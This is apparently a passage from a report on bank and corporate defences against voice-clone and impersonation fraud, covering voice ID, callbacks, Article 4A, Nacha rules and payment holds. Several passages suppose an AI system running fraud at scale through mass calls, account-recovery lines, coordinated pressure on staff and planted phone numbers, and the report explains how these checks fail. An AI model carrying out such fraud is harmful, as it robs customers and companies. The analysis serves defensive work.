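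Software turns the sample into a voiceprint, a set of numbers describing the voice. The benefits agency Services Australia uses spectrograms for this, according to the Australian Government Architecture website. A spectrogram charts a sound's energy at each frequency over time. The Irish bank AIB lists pitch, cadence, accent and vocal tract length among more than 100 characteristics in *What is Voice ID?*.

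When someone later calls and claims to be the customer, the software analyses the caller's voice in the same way and scores how closely it matches the stored voiceprint. It accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

Nobody sounds exactly the same twice, and strangers sometimes sound alike, so at any match threshold the system will sometimes accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) or reject the real customer (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A bank that set it high enough to stop every impostor would also turn away customers with colds or bad phone lines.

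A higher threshold doesn't help much against a good clone, which may resemble the enrolment sample more closely than the customer's own voice sometimes does. Institutions can therefore add a second program that looks for traces of artificial speech, regardless of whose voice it is. Suppliers often sell this as part of "liveness detection". *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such detectors, DeepSonar and AASIST, which look for irregularities in how the sound's frequencies change over time. The paper also describes watermarking, where the speech generator hides a detectable signal in its output. Watermarking helps only if the attacker's generator adds the watermark.

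A detector also has a threshold, so it misses some clones and flags some real callers. It may also miss clones made with a tool that its developers had not seen. The banks discussed here don't tell customers how often a current clone gets past both their matching software and their detector. A laboratory's error rate wouldn't establish this either, because the rate at each bank depends on the cloning tool, the phone line and the threshold the bank has chosen.

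### What a small failure rate is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a clone passes 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries a single account will probably fail, but an attacker who tries 100 has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting into at least one.

The table shows how the odds change with the bank's other rules. Each row assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt's result doesn't affect the next.

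| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 tries on one account, no lockout | 87 per cent |
| 3 tries on one account, then a lockout | 6 per cent |
| 1 try on each of 100 accounts | 87 per cent |
| 3 tries on each of 100 accounts | 99.8 per cent |
| 1 try per account, but the bank spots the pattern and blocks the attacker after 20 calls | 33 per cent |
| 1 try on each of 100 accounts, plus a device check that the attacker passes 1 per cent of the time | 2 per cent |

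A lockout protects one customer's account well but does little against an attacker who moves on to the next. To stop that attacker, the bank has to notice what calls about different customers have in common, such as the equipment they come from.

The device check helps most because the attacker has to pass both tests on the same account. To get the odds back to 87 per cent, the attacker would have to try about 10,000 accounts, with a voice sample and some account details for each. That would be a lot of work for a gang, but it might not be for an AI system that could collect the samples and make the calls itself. However, 10,000 failed calls would be hard to hide.

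Real attempts are not independent, which could help either the bank or the attacker. If a clone fails because the attacker had only a few seconds of poor audio, it will probably fail again. But if a new cloning tool reliably gets past a bank's detector, the pass rate could jump for every customer at once.

### Whether people can hear the difference

A bank adviser often hears the same caller as the voice authentication software and might notice something odd. Bhatti and colleagues tested how well people notice such oddities in the openings of scam calls.

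The researchers wrote four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, and included "ums" and pauses in them. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and the researchers generated matching versions from the same scripts with two commercial AI voices. This produced 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half human and half AI. Twenty-two people in the United States then labelled every clip as human, AI or unsure.

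On average the listeners got 6 of the 16 right, or 37.5 per cent. Picking at random among the three possible answers, including "unsure", would have averaged 33 per cent. The researchers call the result worse than chance, but they compare it with the 50 per cent expected from a choice between two answers, and they counted "unsure" as wrong. A more useful measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often listeners said "AI" when the voice was artificial with how often they said it when the voice was human. It was close to zero, so the listeners could hardly tell the two apart.

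The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Many listeners took hesitations as a sign of a real person, but the AI clips had them too. Participants who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged 6.4 correct answers, hardly better than the group as a whole.

The study is small, and because its AI voices didn't imitate specific people, it can't show whether a mother would recognise a fake of her son. But a call-centre adviser has usually never met the customer, which is closer to the position of these listeners. The listeners also knew that some of the voices were artificial, whereas an adviser may not be considering that possibility.

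### The demonstrations and what followed

In February 2023 a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds bank account using an imitation of his voice made with free AI software (IAPP, 2023). In response, Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, recommended that every organisation using voice authentication replace it as soon as possible.

A Guardian Australia reporter soon repeated the experiment on Centrelink, the benefits service run by Services Australia. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that four minutes of speech were enough to make the clone, and that the agency's website claimed the system had liveness detection. The reporter also needed a customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* puts the system's users at 3.8 million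 Centrelink customers, with another 7.1 million at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). In April a Wall Street Journal reporter also fooled her own bank, according to *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* by FS-ISAC, the financial industry's security network.

All three attacked their own accounts, so they had as much clean audio as they wanted and knew their own details. The tests showed that a clone could pass, but they did not measure how often a thief's clone would pass.

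On 22 July 2025, Altman said he was terrified that some financial institutions "will accept the voiceprint as authentication", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. By then, these institutions had had more than two years to react to the demonstrations.

Lloyds, the bank in the first demonstration, still offers Voice ID and still tells customers that "only you" can use your voice to get into your account. Halifax and Bank of Scotland, two other brands in its group, do the same on their *Voice ID* pages. HSBC assures British customers on its *Telephone banking* page that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". That was reasonable to believe in 2015 but is now false.

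The British tax authority, HMRC, expanded its system in the same month that Altman spoke. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) set out a schedule for offering enrolment on five phone lines between July and November 2025, starting with income tax collected through employers. Customers who enrol no longer answer security questions at the start of a call. HMRC had once deleted about five million voiceprints for reasons unrelated to cloning. Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state-held database* explains that the privacy regulator had ruled against the way HMRC collected them.

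Other institutions adopted the technology for the first time after the demonstrations:

- In May 2024 Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice authentication as part of a €34 million upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.
- An American credit union planned to introduce it at the start of 2026, in Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*.
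- VietinBank in Vietnam had deployed it by July 2026 and said that a voice's features cannot be copied exactly, according to Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng*.

The clearest withdrawal was by a supplier, Amazon, which stopped selling its voice authentication service for call centres to new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blames Amazon's poor handling of the product. Amazon was directing customers to Pindrop, which also analyses callers' voices. Microsoft announced a similar feature for its own call-centre software in *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), with optional one-time passwords and general release set for September 2026.

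The situation in the United States is much like that in Britain. Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* and Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* still describe voice checks for callers, as does the investment firm Vanguard. The table also lists Ulster Bank's *Voice ID*, Bank Australia and the ATO, whose current terms are in its *Privacy notice* (2026).

| Institution | Use of voice authentication | As of |
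|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland | Kept, in place of remembered security details | 2026 |
| HSBC UK | Kept, in place of a security number | May 2026 |
| Ulster Bank | Kept, in place of a password | July 2026 |
| AIB | Kept; may still ask security questions | August 2026 |
| Wells Fargo | Kept | July 2026 |
| Fidelity | Kept | July 2026 |
| Vanguard | Kept for calls; codes and passkeys also in use | August 2026 |
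| Charles Schwab | Kept; may require a PIN for riskier transactions | May 2026, in text dated 2014 |
| Bank Australia | Kept | December 2025 |
| HMRC | Extended to more phone lines | 2025 |
| ATO | Kept, in place of a series of questions | January 2026 |
| Services Australia | Kept, in place of a PIN or questions | February 2026 |

None of these institutions has withdrawn voice authentication. The list is not exhaustive, however, and some banks may have dropped the service without announcing it. The institutions also don't disclose everything they check. Lloyds may well have added a better detector since 2023, and it would have good reason not to publicise how it works.

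There is some evidence of changes behind the scenes. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a March and April 2025 survey of 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes, 47 per cent were preparing for them, and 20 per cent had no formal plan. The bankers and analysts in the article mostly want to combine voice with a PIN, a security question or signals from the caller's device, and none of them proposes giving up voice authentication.

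### Why a broken check survives

Voice authentication replaced security questions, which already worked badly. Before Barclays introduced it, about 10 per cent of callers could not get access, and many of them were genuine customers. Security questions also became less secure as personal data leaked. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center told KQED that Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers and addresses were all "readily available". A thief who buys a list of dates of birth can answer questions about thousands of people, but has to clone each voice separately.

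Voice authentication also stops thieves who don't use a cloned voice. HSBC UK (2021) said that Voice ID had prevented almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and that the rate of attempts had halved. These are the bank's own figures, from before convincing clones were cheap to make, and other checks might have stopped some of that fraud anyway. But they suggest how much HSBC thinks it would lose by turning the system off.

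Voice checks are also convenient. They shorten calls, which cuts staff costs, and they suit people who struggle with passwords. Shearman (2026), in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, points out that extra controls would hit customers who depend on voice for accessibility hardest. A bank can issue a new password in minutes, but she notes that a voice is hard to revoke once someone has copied it.

A bank may be acting sensibly if it keeps a voice check that a determined attacker can beat, provided few attackers are that determined. The bank's own money is often at stake. Vanguard, for instance, promises to refund unauthorised withdrawals to customers who have followed its security rules, so a wave of callers using cloned voices would cost it directly. Such firms still use voice authentication, which suggests that their losses from cloned voices are still small or that their other checks are catching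 these callers.

This counts against the hardening view, though, because most of the institutions in the table kept telling customers after the 2023 demonstrations that their voices were unique. If the voice check survives because few criminals have bothered to exploit it, its record depends on attackers working at human speed. The best counterargument is that banks have added other checks instead of removing this one, which would be real hardening. The survey supports this to some extent, but it covers deepfakes in general and doesn't show how many banks would still authenticate a caller by voice alone.

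### What can replace a voice

The strongest replacements test for possession of a device, which a clone does nothing to imitate. A passkey is the best-known example. When the customer sets one up, their phone or computer creates two mathematically linked keys. The bank stores the public key, while the private key stays with the customer's device or in an encrypted account shared between their devices. Logging in then works like this:

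1. The bank sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The customer unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN.
3. The device uses the private key to sign the number.
4. The bank checks the signature against the public key.

The customer never sees the private key, so even a persuasive caller can't talk them into reading it out. A fake website can't collect it either, because the device uses each passkey only with the web address it was made for.

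Passkeys work on websites and in apps, but a customer can't speak one down the phone. For calls, banks use device binding, which links the account to a particular phone, usually through a key inside the bank's app. HSBC offers this to callers. The adviser or automated system starts a check, and the customer must log in to the app to confirm it or reject it, so a voice clone alone can't pass.

App confirmation is weaker than a passkey because the customer can approve the wrong request. A thief might call the bank posing as the customer while also calling the customer posing as the bank, and tell the customer to press "confirm". *Banking's Authentication Problem Has Changed*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, lists push approval and texted codes among the methods that attackers increasingly bypass. The Alliance has an interest in promoting passkeys, but the weakness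 is real. In ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Fraudcast* (2026), the American Bankers Association also recommends passkeys against phishing.

Passkeys would reduce unauthorised fraud but wouldn't stop most APP scams, because no authentication check can detect whether someone has deceived the customer.

They also exclude some people. In New Zealand, a man complained on his wife's behalf that her bank's move to app-based confirmation discriminated against older customers. The Banking Ombudsman rejected the complaint because the change applied to everyone and was part of an industry-wide shift (*Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers*, 2025). Even so, customers without a smartphone need some way to reach their money.

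### Account recovery

When customers lose their phones, a bank has to let them back into their accounts without the device it normally relies on. If a phone call is enough to regain access, an attacker can claim to have lost a phone and bypass the passkey.

Adding a second check makes an attack harder only if the bank requires callers to pass both. Suppose the illustrative clone passes the voice check 2 per cent of the time and stolen data would answer the security questions 5 per cent of the time. If the bank requires both, the attacker gets in once in 1,000 attempts. If it falls back on the questions whenever the voice check fails, the attacker gets in about 69 times in 1,000, compared with 50 if there were no voice check. Lloyds falls back on security questions when Voice ID fails, although a failed match could make its staff more careful.

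At HSBC, one recovery route can open several others. A customer who has forgotten their telephone security number can reset it by calling the bank. They can then use the number to register a voiceprint, or to sign up for online and mobile banking if they haven't already. The mobile banking app can confirm their identity on later calls. HSBC presumably checks callers carefully before resetting the number, because all the later steps depend on that number.

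The consequences also depend on what a caller can do after passing the voice check. In 2013, Barclays customers who passed could ask for their balance but not move money. Halifax now lists transfers, replacement PINs and security number changes among the services on its automated line, but doesn't say which of them need a further check.

After thieves stole card data from the retailers Target and Home Depot, some of them reset customers' PINs through banks' automated phone lines and withdrew cash, according to Techlicious. Banks introduced voice authentication partly to stop this. Texted codes can be stolen too. The Finance Buff describes SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's codes.

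An AI system that could not break a passkey would have good reason to try the bank's recovery line instead, where it could make many calls at once and try a different story on each. A bank can limit what a successful call gains by alerting the customer's old device and restricting payments from a new one for a few days. It can also require a branch visit with identity documents. An AI system would need an accomplice for that, but a customer who had lost their phone abroad would be unable to visit a branch too.

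## Callback and company approval rules

A good voice clone can beat voice authentication because the software has to judge whether the voice on the line is genuine. A callback avoids that judgement because the employee places a new call to a number already on file. Even a perfect imitation should therefore not help the attacker, provided the employee makes the call. In February 2026 the Italian private bank Fideuram sent thieves about €95 million after a phone call placed by the thieves themselves seemed to confirm a secret deal.

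### The procedure

In a callback, a bank asks its customer whether they really sent an order, while a company asks its supplier whether it really changed its bank account.

Suppose a bank receives an email, apparently from a business customer, asking it to wire $400,000 to a recipient the customer has never paid before. Details vary between banks, but a careful callback goes like this:

1. The clerk stops the payment, however urgent the email sounds.
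2. The clerk looks up the phone number the customer gave when it opened the account, and ignores any number in the email.
3. The clerk calls that number and asks for someone on the customer's list of authorised people, preferably not the apparent sender.
4. That person states the amount, the recipient's name and the account number.
5. The clerk logs the number dialled, the time, the person's name and the answers.
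6. A second employee compares the log with the order and releases the payment.

The customer should state the details because a busy person may say yes to almost anything a clerk reads out. A customer who never sent the order can't state them, and if a thief altered a real order, the customer will give the original account number.

Now suppose a supplier emails a company to say that it has changed banks.

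1. The accounts clerk leaves the old details in place and holds any unpaid invoices.
2. The clerk takes the supplier's phone number from the signed contract, or from the supplier file as it stood before the email arrived.
3. The clerk calls and asks for a known contact or for the accounts department.
4. The contact confirms that the account has changed and reads out the new number. If an invoice is due, the contact also confirms the amount.
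5. The clerk logs the call.
6. A colleague who did not handle the request approves the new details and releases the first payment to them.

The company has to call the supplier when the supplier's bank details change. If it waits until the next invoice, the false account number will already be in the supplier file, and payments to it will look routine. The bank's callback won't catch the mistake either, because the company did order the payment and will confirm it.

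A callback is one way of confirming a request through a separate channel. An employee can also walk to the executive's office or use the company's internal messaging system. Replying to the suspicious email or calling the number in its signature doesn't count as using a separate channel. Who opened the channels matters more than how many there are, because a text message, a phone call and an email that all come from the attacker are no better than one of them alone.

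### Why a perfect voice does not help

When a clerk calls a supplier back on the number on file, the phone network connects the call to whoever holds that number rather than to the thief. The check works just as well if the clerk has never spoken to the employee who answers.

An incoming call doesn't prove who is calling, even if the right name appears on the screen, because callers can fake the displayed number. An employee who hangs up and calls that number back is usually safe, because the call goes to the number's real holder. But the employee has to know that the number belongs to the right person, so it is better to look up that person's number than to rely on the one displayed.

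To get past a callback, the attacker has to put a false number on file, divert the call, persuade the employee not to make it, or deceive the person who answers. A better clone helps only indirectly, for example by making a fake executive more persuasive when he says there is no time to check.

Code words also work without anyone recognising a voice. A family or finance team agrees on a secret word in advance, and a caller who asks for money has to give it. This is useful when a callback is impossible, for example when a relative has lost their phone and calls from a stranger's. But an attacker who has read the team's email may find the word there, and one posing as a colleague may talk someone into saying it first. The team should replace the word after each use, because anyone listening in will have heard it.

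Companies also use dual approval, in which one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. How much protection this adds depends on whether the second person checks the request. If each employee would miss 10 per cent of false requests, for example, two independent checks would let 1 per cent through, but the figure would stay at 10 per cent if the second employee approved everything without checking.

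| What the second approver does | Chance that the false payment goes out |
|---|---|
| Checks independently every time | 1 per cent |
| Checks independently half the time | 5.5 per cent |
| Only confirms that the first person signed | 10 per cent |

Even the 1 per cent figure assumes that the two employees make unrelated mistakes. An attacker who contacts both of them can give each a reason to trust the other.

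### The Fideuram theft

The thieves at Fideuram appear to have done that. Much of the public story comes from unnamed sources and the newspaper Corriere della Sera's reconstruction of the investigation. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two people familiar with the matter. Fideuram and its owner, Intesa Sanpaolo, declined to comment.

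La Verità's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* gives the fullest account of the bank's side. On 23 February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa. It didn't come from the number Molesini knew. The sender said that a lawyer would call about buying a foreign bank, and that the purchase had to go through Fideuram because a leak might bring in the Italian market regulator.

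The story was believable. According to La Verità, Intesa had lost another deal months earlier after leaks. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) gives the pretext as technical problems at Intesa. It adds that nearly €100 million was a normal sum for such a deal and that a bank managing €450 billion could easily afford it. The demand for secrecy also gave Molesini a reason not to ask colleagues about the deal.

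The lawyer then called, and he sounded like a senior partner at the international law firm A&O Shearman whom Molesini knew personally. According to the sources, the callers had copied the partner's voice with AI. Molesini also received eleven documents, including a confidentiality agreement and a power of attorney that Messina had apparently signed, followed by the account details for the transfers.

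On the same day, someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive told the bank's head of treasury and payments that Molesini would call to order "urgent and confidential" transfers. Molesini did order them, which would have seemed to confirm what the impostor had said. The money left within a few hours, mostly for China and Hong Kong, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

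The lawyer's call seemed to confirm the message, but it was not a callback, because the attackers chose who called whom. Voice authentication would not have helped the treasury staff either, because the real chairman gave them the order.

The reported sums don't add up. Reuters gives about €95 million sent, about €53 million recovered and about €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million unaccounted for. La Verità puts the missing sum at €39.5 million, which narrows the gap to €2.5 million. Rounding might explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one. La Verità also found a €38 million charge "not related to ordinary operations" in Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026, where the same line had been zero a year earlier. The bank does not say the charge is the fraud loss.

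Several ordinary controls could have stopped the payment:

| Point in the fraud | Control | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number | The chairman calls Messina on the number he already has | Messina sent no message |
| Call in the lawyer's voice | The chairman hangs up and calls the law firm's switchboard | The lawyer knows of no deal |
| Power of attorney | Someone asks Intesa's legal department to confirm it | Messina did not sign it |
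| False chief executive contacts the head of treasury | The head of treasury calls the chief executive on an internal number | The chief executive made no such request |
| Chairman orders the transfers | The bank accepts payment orders only from executives with that power | The chairman had no operational role |
| Transfers to new foreign recipients | A second approver asks Intesa about the purchase, using contacts on file | No purchase exists |
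| Release of the money | The bank holds large first payments | Nothing alone, but staff gain time to call |

La Verità makes the same point about a call to Messina or to the real lawyer. But if the treasury staff had called Molesini on his usual number, that would not have stopped the fraud, because he really wanted the transfers and would have confirmed them. The call has to go to the person whose authority the request rests on, which here was Messina.

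It is not publicly known how many of these controls Fideuram had. La Verità writes that it is still unclear which levels of approval were involved. Molesini was a non-executive chairman, so either the bank's rules let staff act on his word or somebody made an exception. The reports also don't establish whether the bank required callbacks for new recipients, or whether anyone tried to make one. The bank did have some working defences. Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp* says the transfers set off its internal security systems, which led to a quick alert to other banks, but the money had gone by then.

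The case is therefore good evidence of how attackers avoid callbacks, but weak evidence of how well callbacks work when people make them. It also suggests that the cloned voice mattered less than the headlines imply. La Verità describes two earlier Italian cases. The engineering company Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million in 2018 after false emails and contact from a supposed lawyer, and the betting company Sisal lost €5.5 million to the same scheme in 2019. In May 2026 a manager at another bank authorised €23.8 million in transfers because of emails that seemed to come from a colleague. AI can make such frauds more convincing, as it did in 2024 when the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues, but a call to the right person would have exposed all of these frauds.

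The hardening view predicts that institutions learn from losses like these. Eight years after the Maire Tecnimont theft, a large bank still fell for much the same trick. But newspapers don't report the attempts that finance departments stopped with a phone call, so published thefts can't show how often institutions have learned.

### When someone makes the call and it still fails

A callback relies on the number on file, which an attacker can change beforehand. Suppose that in March, someone posing as a supplier emails a company to say that the supplier's accounts department has a new phone number. A clerk updates the file without much thought, because the change doesn't involve a payment. In May, the same person emails new bank details. Another clerk correctly follows the callback rule, calls the number on file and reaches the thief.

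To prevent this, companies have to treat a new phone number as carefully as a new bank account, and confirm it by calling the old one. Recording when each number last changed also helps, because clerks can then avoid using recently changed numbers to confirm large payments. These precautions matter more against an AI system than against a gang. A gang that waits two months on each of a thousand suppliers has to keep track of a thousand stories and pay its staff in the meantime, while software can wait at very little expense.

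A callback can reach the thief even when the number on file is correct. SIM swapping, which criminals use to steal texted codes, also redirects voice calls. So does call forwarding, if the attacker can get into the phone account or the company's internet phone system. The voice clone then becomes useful again, because the clerk hears the expected voice on the expected number. The clerk is relying on the phone company's identity checks, which may be weaker than the bank's. If the clerk also calls a switchboard, or a second contact on a different network, the attacker has to hijack two lines.

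Written channels have the same weakness. Forbes Italia, citing International Cyber Digest, reports that criminals took over a certified email account at Italy's interior ministry and used it to send the financial company Revolut a fake request from investigators. Revolut handed over files on about 700 customers. The address was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the fraud, but calling the ministry on a known number might have.

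Attackers will usually find it easier to prevent the callback. Their story usually includes a reason not to call: the deal is secret, the deadline is an hour away, or the chief executive is on a plane. Junior employees may also be reluctant to call, because delaying a real order from the chief executive risks an unpleasant conversation, whereas if they obey a false one they have at least done as they were told. A callback rule can't survive many exceptions for important people, because those are the people attackers impersonate. A company that makes secret acquisitions can name two people in advance whom the treasury may always call about them. Executives also have to accept, publicly and in advance, that staff will sometimes keep them waiting.

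An AI system may be good at this kind of pressure. It can research who is travelling, choose a pretext that fits the company's recent news, and contact two employees at once with matching stories. The thieves at Fideuram did roughly this, and nothing in the reports suggests that they used software to plan it.

Finally, the customer who answers the bank's call may sincerely confirm a fraudulent payment. If a bank had called the Missouri house buyer before sending the $1.3 million to a false title company, the buyer would have confirmed the amount, the recipient and the account number. U.S. Bank's *Battling payments fraud* quotes a specialist who calls such transfers "legitimate payments" and therefore very hard to detect. Asking "Did you order this payment?" only establishes authorisation. A bank has a better chance of catching the fraud if it asks "How did you get the account number, and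 have you called the recipient on a number you had before?", because this may prompt the customer to make that call. The question will not stop the payment if a scammer has coached the customer to lie.

### The law on wires

Callbacks take time, and the law firm Baird Holm warns in *Bank Frauds and Fallout* that having to review transactions by hand would slow commerce to a crawl. Banks and companies therefore need a reason to make the calls.

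For American banks, part of the reason is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state enacts in its own version. Article 4A governs wires and similar business transfers, and it decides who bears the loss when a thief sends a bank an order in a customer's name. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the customer has to stand by the order in either of these situations:

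1. The customer authorised the order, or someone did so with the legal power to act for the customer.
2. The customer and the bank had agreed on a "security procedure" to verify orders, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded limits the customer had set.

If neither applies, the bank generally bears the loss. The second situation has an exception for customers who can prove that the thief did not get in through their staff or systems.

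New York's older definition of a security procedure, in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2014), already included "callback procedures" alongside codes, identifying words and encryption. It also stated that comparing a signature with a specimen does not by itself count as a security procedure. Counsel Stack's *Security Procedure* (2026) shows that New York replaced this definition on 3 June 2026.

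Other states had updated their definitions earlier. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Security procedure* took effect in January 2025, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.4A-201* (2025) contains the same changes. Under both, requiring orders to come from a known email address, internet address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. Such a check is weak because attackers can fake or take over all three.

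The updated definitions also add "sounds" and "biometrics" to the permitted methods, so voice authentication can now count as a security procedure in those states, though not necessarily a commercially reasonable one.

Judges decide what is commercially reasonable, and they have to consider:

- what the customer told the bank it wanted
- what the bank knew about the customer, including the size, type and frequency of its usual orders
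- which other procedures the bank offered
- which procedures similar banks and customers generally use

Under this test, a bank probably would not need to make a callback for every $500 payment, but it might struggle to defend sending a company's first $5 million wire abroad with only a password as a check. Because the test compares a bank with similar banks, the standard can also rise without new legislation. As more banks adopt callbacks for large wires, a bank without them finds it harder to call its own procedure reasonable. Defences should improve this way, but the process is slow. A judge applies the test after a loss, and a bank can pass by being no worse than its peers, even if attackers can now get past all of their procedures.

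If a company refuses a reasonable procedure that its bank offers, the bank may instead use a weaker one that the company chooses. The law then treats the weaker procedure as reasonable, provided the company has agreed on record to stand by any order the bank accepts under it, authorised or not. A company that turns down callbacks to save time therefore takes on the risk of forged orders.

Article 4A has little effect on the frauds that a supplier callback would prevent. When an employee with authority orders a payment to a false supplier, the company has authorised it, so the quality of the bank's security procedure makes no difference. The law therefore pushes banks to confirm who sent an order, but leaves companies to detect the deception themselves.

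Insurance can give companies another reason to make the call. A crime policy may cover payments that a deceived employee sends, and the insurer can make this cover conditional on a callback. A company with such a policy also needs to keep the log, because it may have to prove what it did. Policy wording differs, so this incentive may not apply to every insured company.

### The Nacha rules

A company can pay a false supplier through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) as well as by wire. Many American companies use this network, which handles transfers in batches, to pay staff and suppliers. Nacha, the organisation that writes the network's rules, introduced new fraud-monitoring duties in two phases in 2026.

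Phase 1 began on 20 March. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains that it covered every bank that sends ACH payments, plus any business or processor that sent at least 6 million payments in 2023 and any bank that received at least 10 million that year. According to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*, only about 175 receiving institutions met the threshold, but they handled around 70 per cent of the volume received. Phase 2 removed the thresholds on 19 June, a federal holiday, so the practical deadline was 22 June. ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* confirms that it went ahead. The duties now apply to every business that sends ACH payments.

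The rules introduce the term "False Pretenses" for payments that someone obtains by misrepresenting their identity, their authority to act for another person, or who owns the receiving account. The term covers business email compromise and false suppliers, but not sellers of goods that don't exist. Senders need procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorised or made under False Pretenses, and must review those procedures at least once a year.

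Nacha does not prescribe a particular procedure, so its rules do not require callbacks. It suggests "change controls" on suppliers' payment details as one example, and a callback would fit that description. A company can exempt kinds of payment it judges to be low-risk, but it can't skip the risk assessment. UniBank's *2026 Nacha rule changes* advises business customers to document their monitoring and use dual control "where appropriate".

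The duties are light in other ways too. Nacha acknowledges that checking payments before processing them gives the best chance of preventing fraud, but doesn't require it. The rules don't change how Article 4A allocates losses. During drafting, Nacha dropped the phrase "commercially reasonable" and replaced "detection system" with "processes and procedures".

The larger change may be for receiving banks, which have a role in this monitoring for the first time (Nacha, 2026). A receiving bank can see that a new account has suddenly taken in supplier payments from several companies, which a callback by any one of those companies would not reveal. It may then return the money or ask the sending bank to check. It is too early to know whether the rules have reduced losses, because phase 2 began less than four months ago.

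### How many companies follow the rules

Most companies have a reason to make callbacks. The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate finance staff, found in its 2026 survey that business email compromise had affected 74 per cent of organisations in 2025, significantly more than in 2023 or 2024. Attempted or actual payment fraud of any kind affected 76 per cent, down from 79 per cent the year before. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the survey drew 465 responses and that Truist, a bank, sponsored it.

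These figures measure how many organisations criminals target, not how many make the call. A survey by Trustpair, which sells software for checking suppliers' bank accounts, comes closer. Shapefin's *Trustpair report reveals AI powered fraud accelerates* gives its results for American companies:

| Practice | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Check suppliers' bank details continuously or in real time | 32 per cent |
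| Have no process for checking them | 13 per cent |
| Use automated tools for checking | 34 per cent, up from 31 |
| Increased their fraud-prevention budget in 2025 | 50 per cent |
| Did not know about the coming Nacha rules | 45 per cent |

Trustpair benefits if companies think they are badly protected, and "continuously" is a standard that suits its product. A company that calls every supplier whose details change could be well protected and still not be counted in the 32 per cent. The article also says that the Nacha rules require companies to validate accounts in advance, but Nacha's explanation contradicts this. The 13 per cent figure depends less on definitions, though it still depends on who answered the survey.

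Companies that have a process may also fail to follow it when staff are busy. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose an AI system sends one convincing request to each of 10,000 companies. Using Trustpair's figure, assume that 13 per cent have no process. Assume also that staff at the rest skip the callback 5 per cent of the time, and that the attacker controls the number on file in one case in 1,000.

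| Why the callback does not protect the company | Companies |
|---|---|
| It has no process | 1,300 |
| It has a process, but staff skip the call | 435 |
| Staff make the call, but reach the attacker | 8 |

On these assumptions, an attacker would gain almost nothing by learning to defeat callbacks. It could instead send more requests and collect from companies that don't call back. If 1 per cent of the 1,743 exposed companies paid, it would get about 17 payments. METR's assumed 5 per cent market share implies roughly 1,240 thefts a year. To reach that number, the attacker would have to contact about 711,000 companies, and it would still need accounts to receive the money.

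By the same calculation, cutting the share of companies with no process from 13 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the number exposed by about two-thirds, to around 600, without any change to the callback itself. In most of the remaining companies, staff would have known the rule and not followed it.

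## Payment delays and the limits of human review

Staff often skip a callback because someone has convinced them there is no time for it. A payment hold gives them that time, and the attacker can't shorten it. This should reduce the advantage of an attacker that works faster than people, provided someone investigates the payment before the hold ends.

### The British rule

For most electronic payments, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) give the payer's bank until the end of the next business day to get the money to the recipient's bank. A bank that suspected fraud previously had to decide by then whether to send the money. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) argues that this was too little time for investment and romance scams, where the victim may trust the scammer more than the bank.

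HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, allow a longer hold when all of these are true:

- The PSP has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It established those grounds by the end of the next business day after receiving the order.
- It needs more time to question the payer, or someone else such as the police or the receiving bank, before deciding whether to pay.

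The bank may hold the payment only for as long as those enquiries take, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after it received the order.

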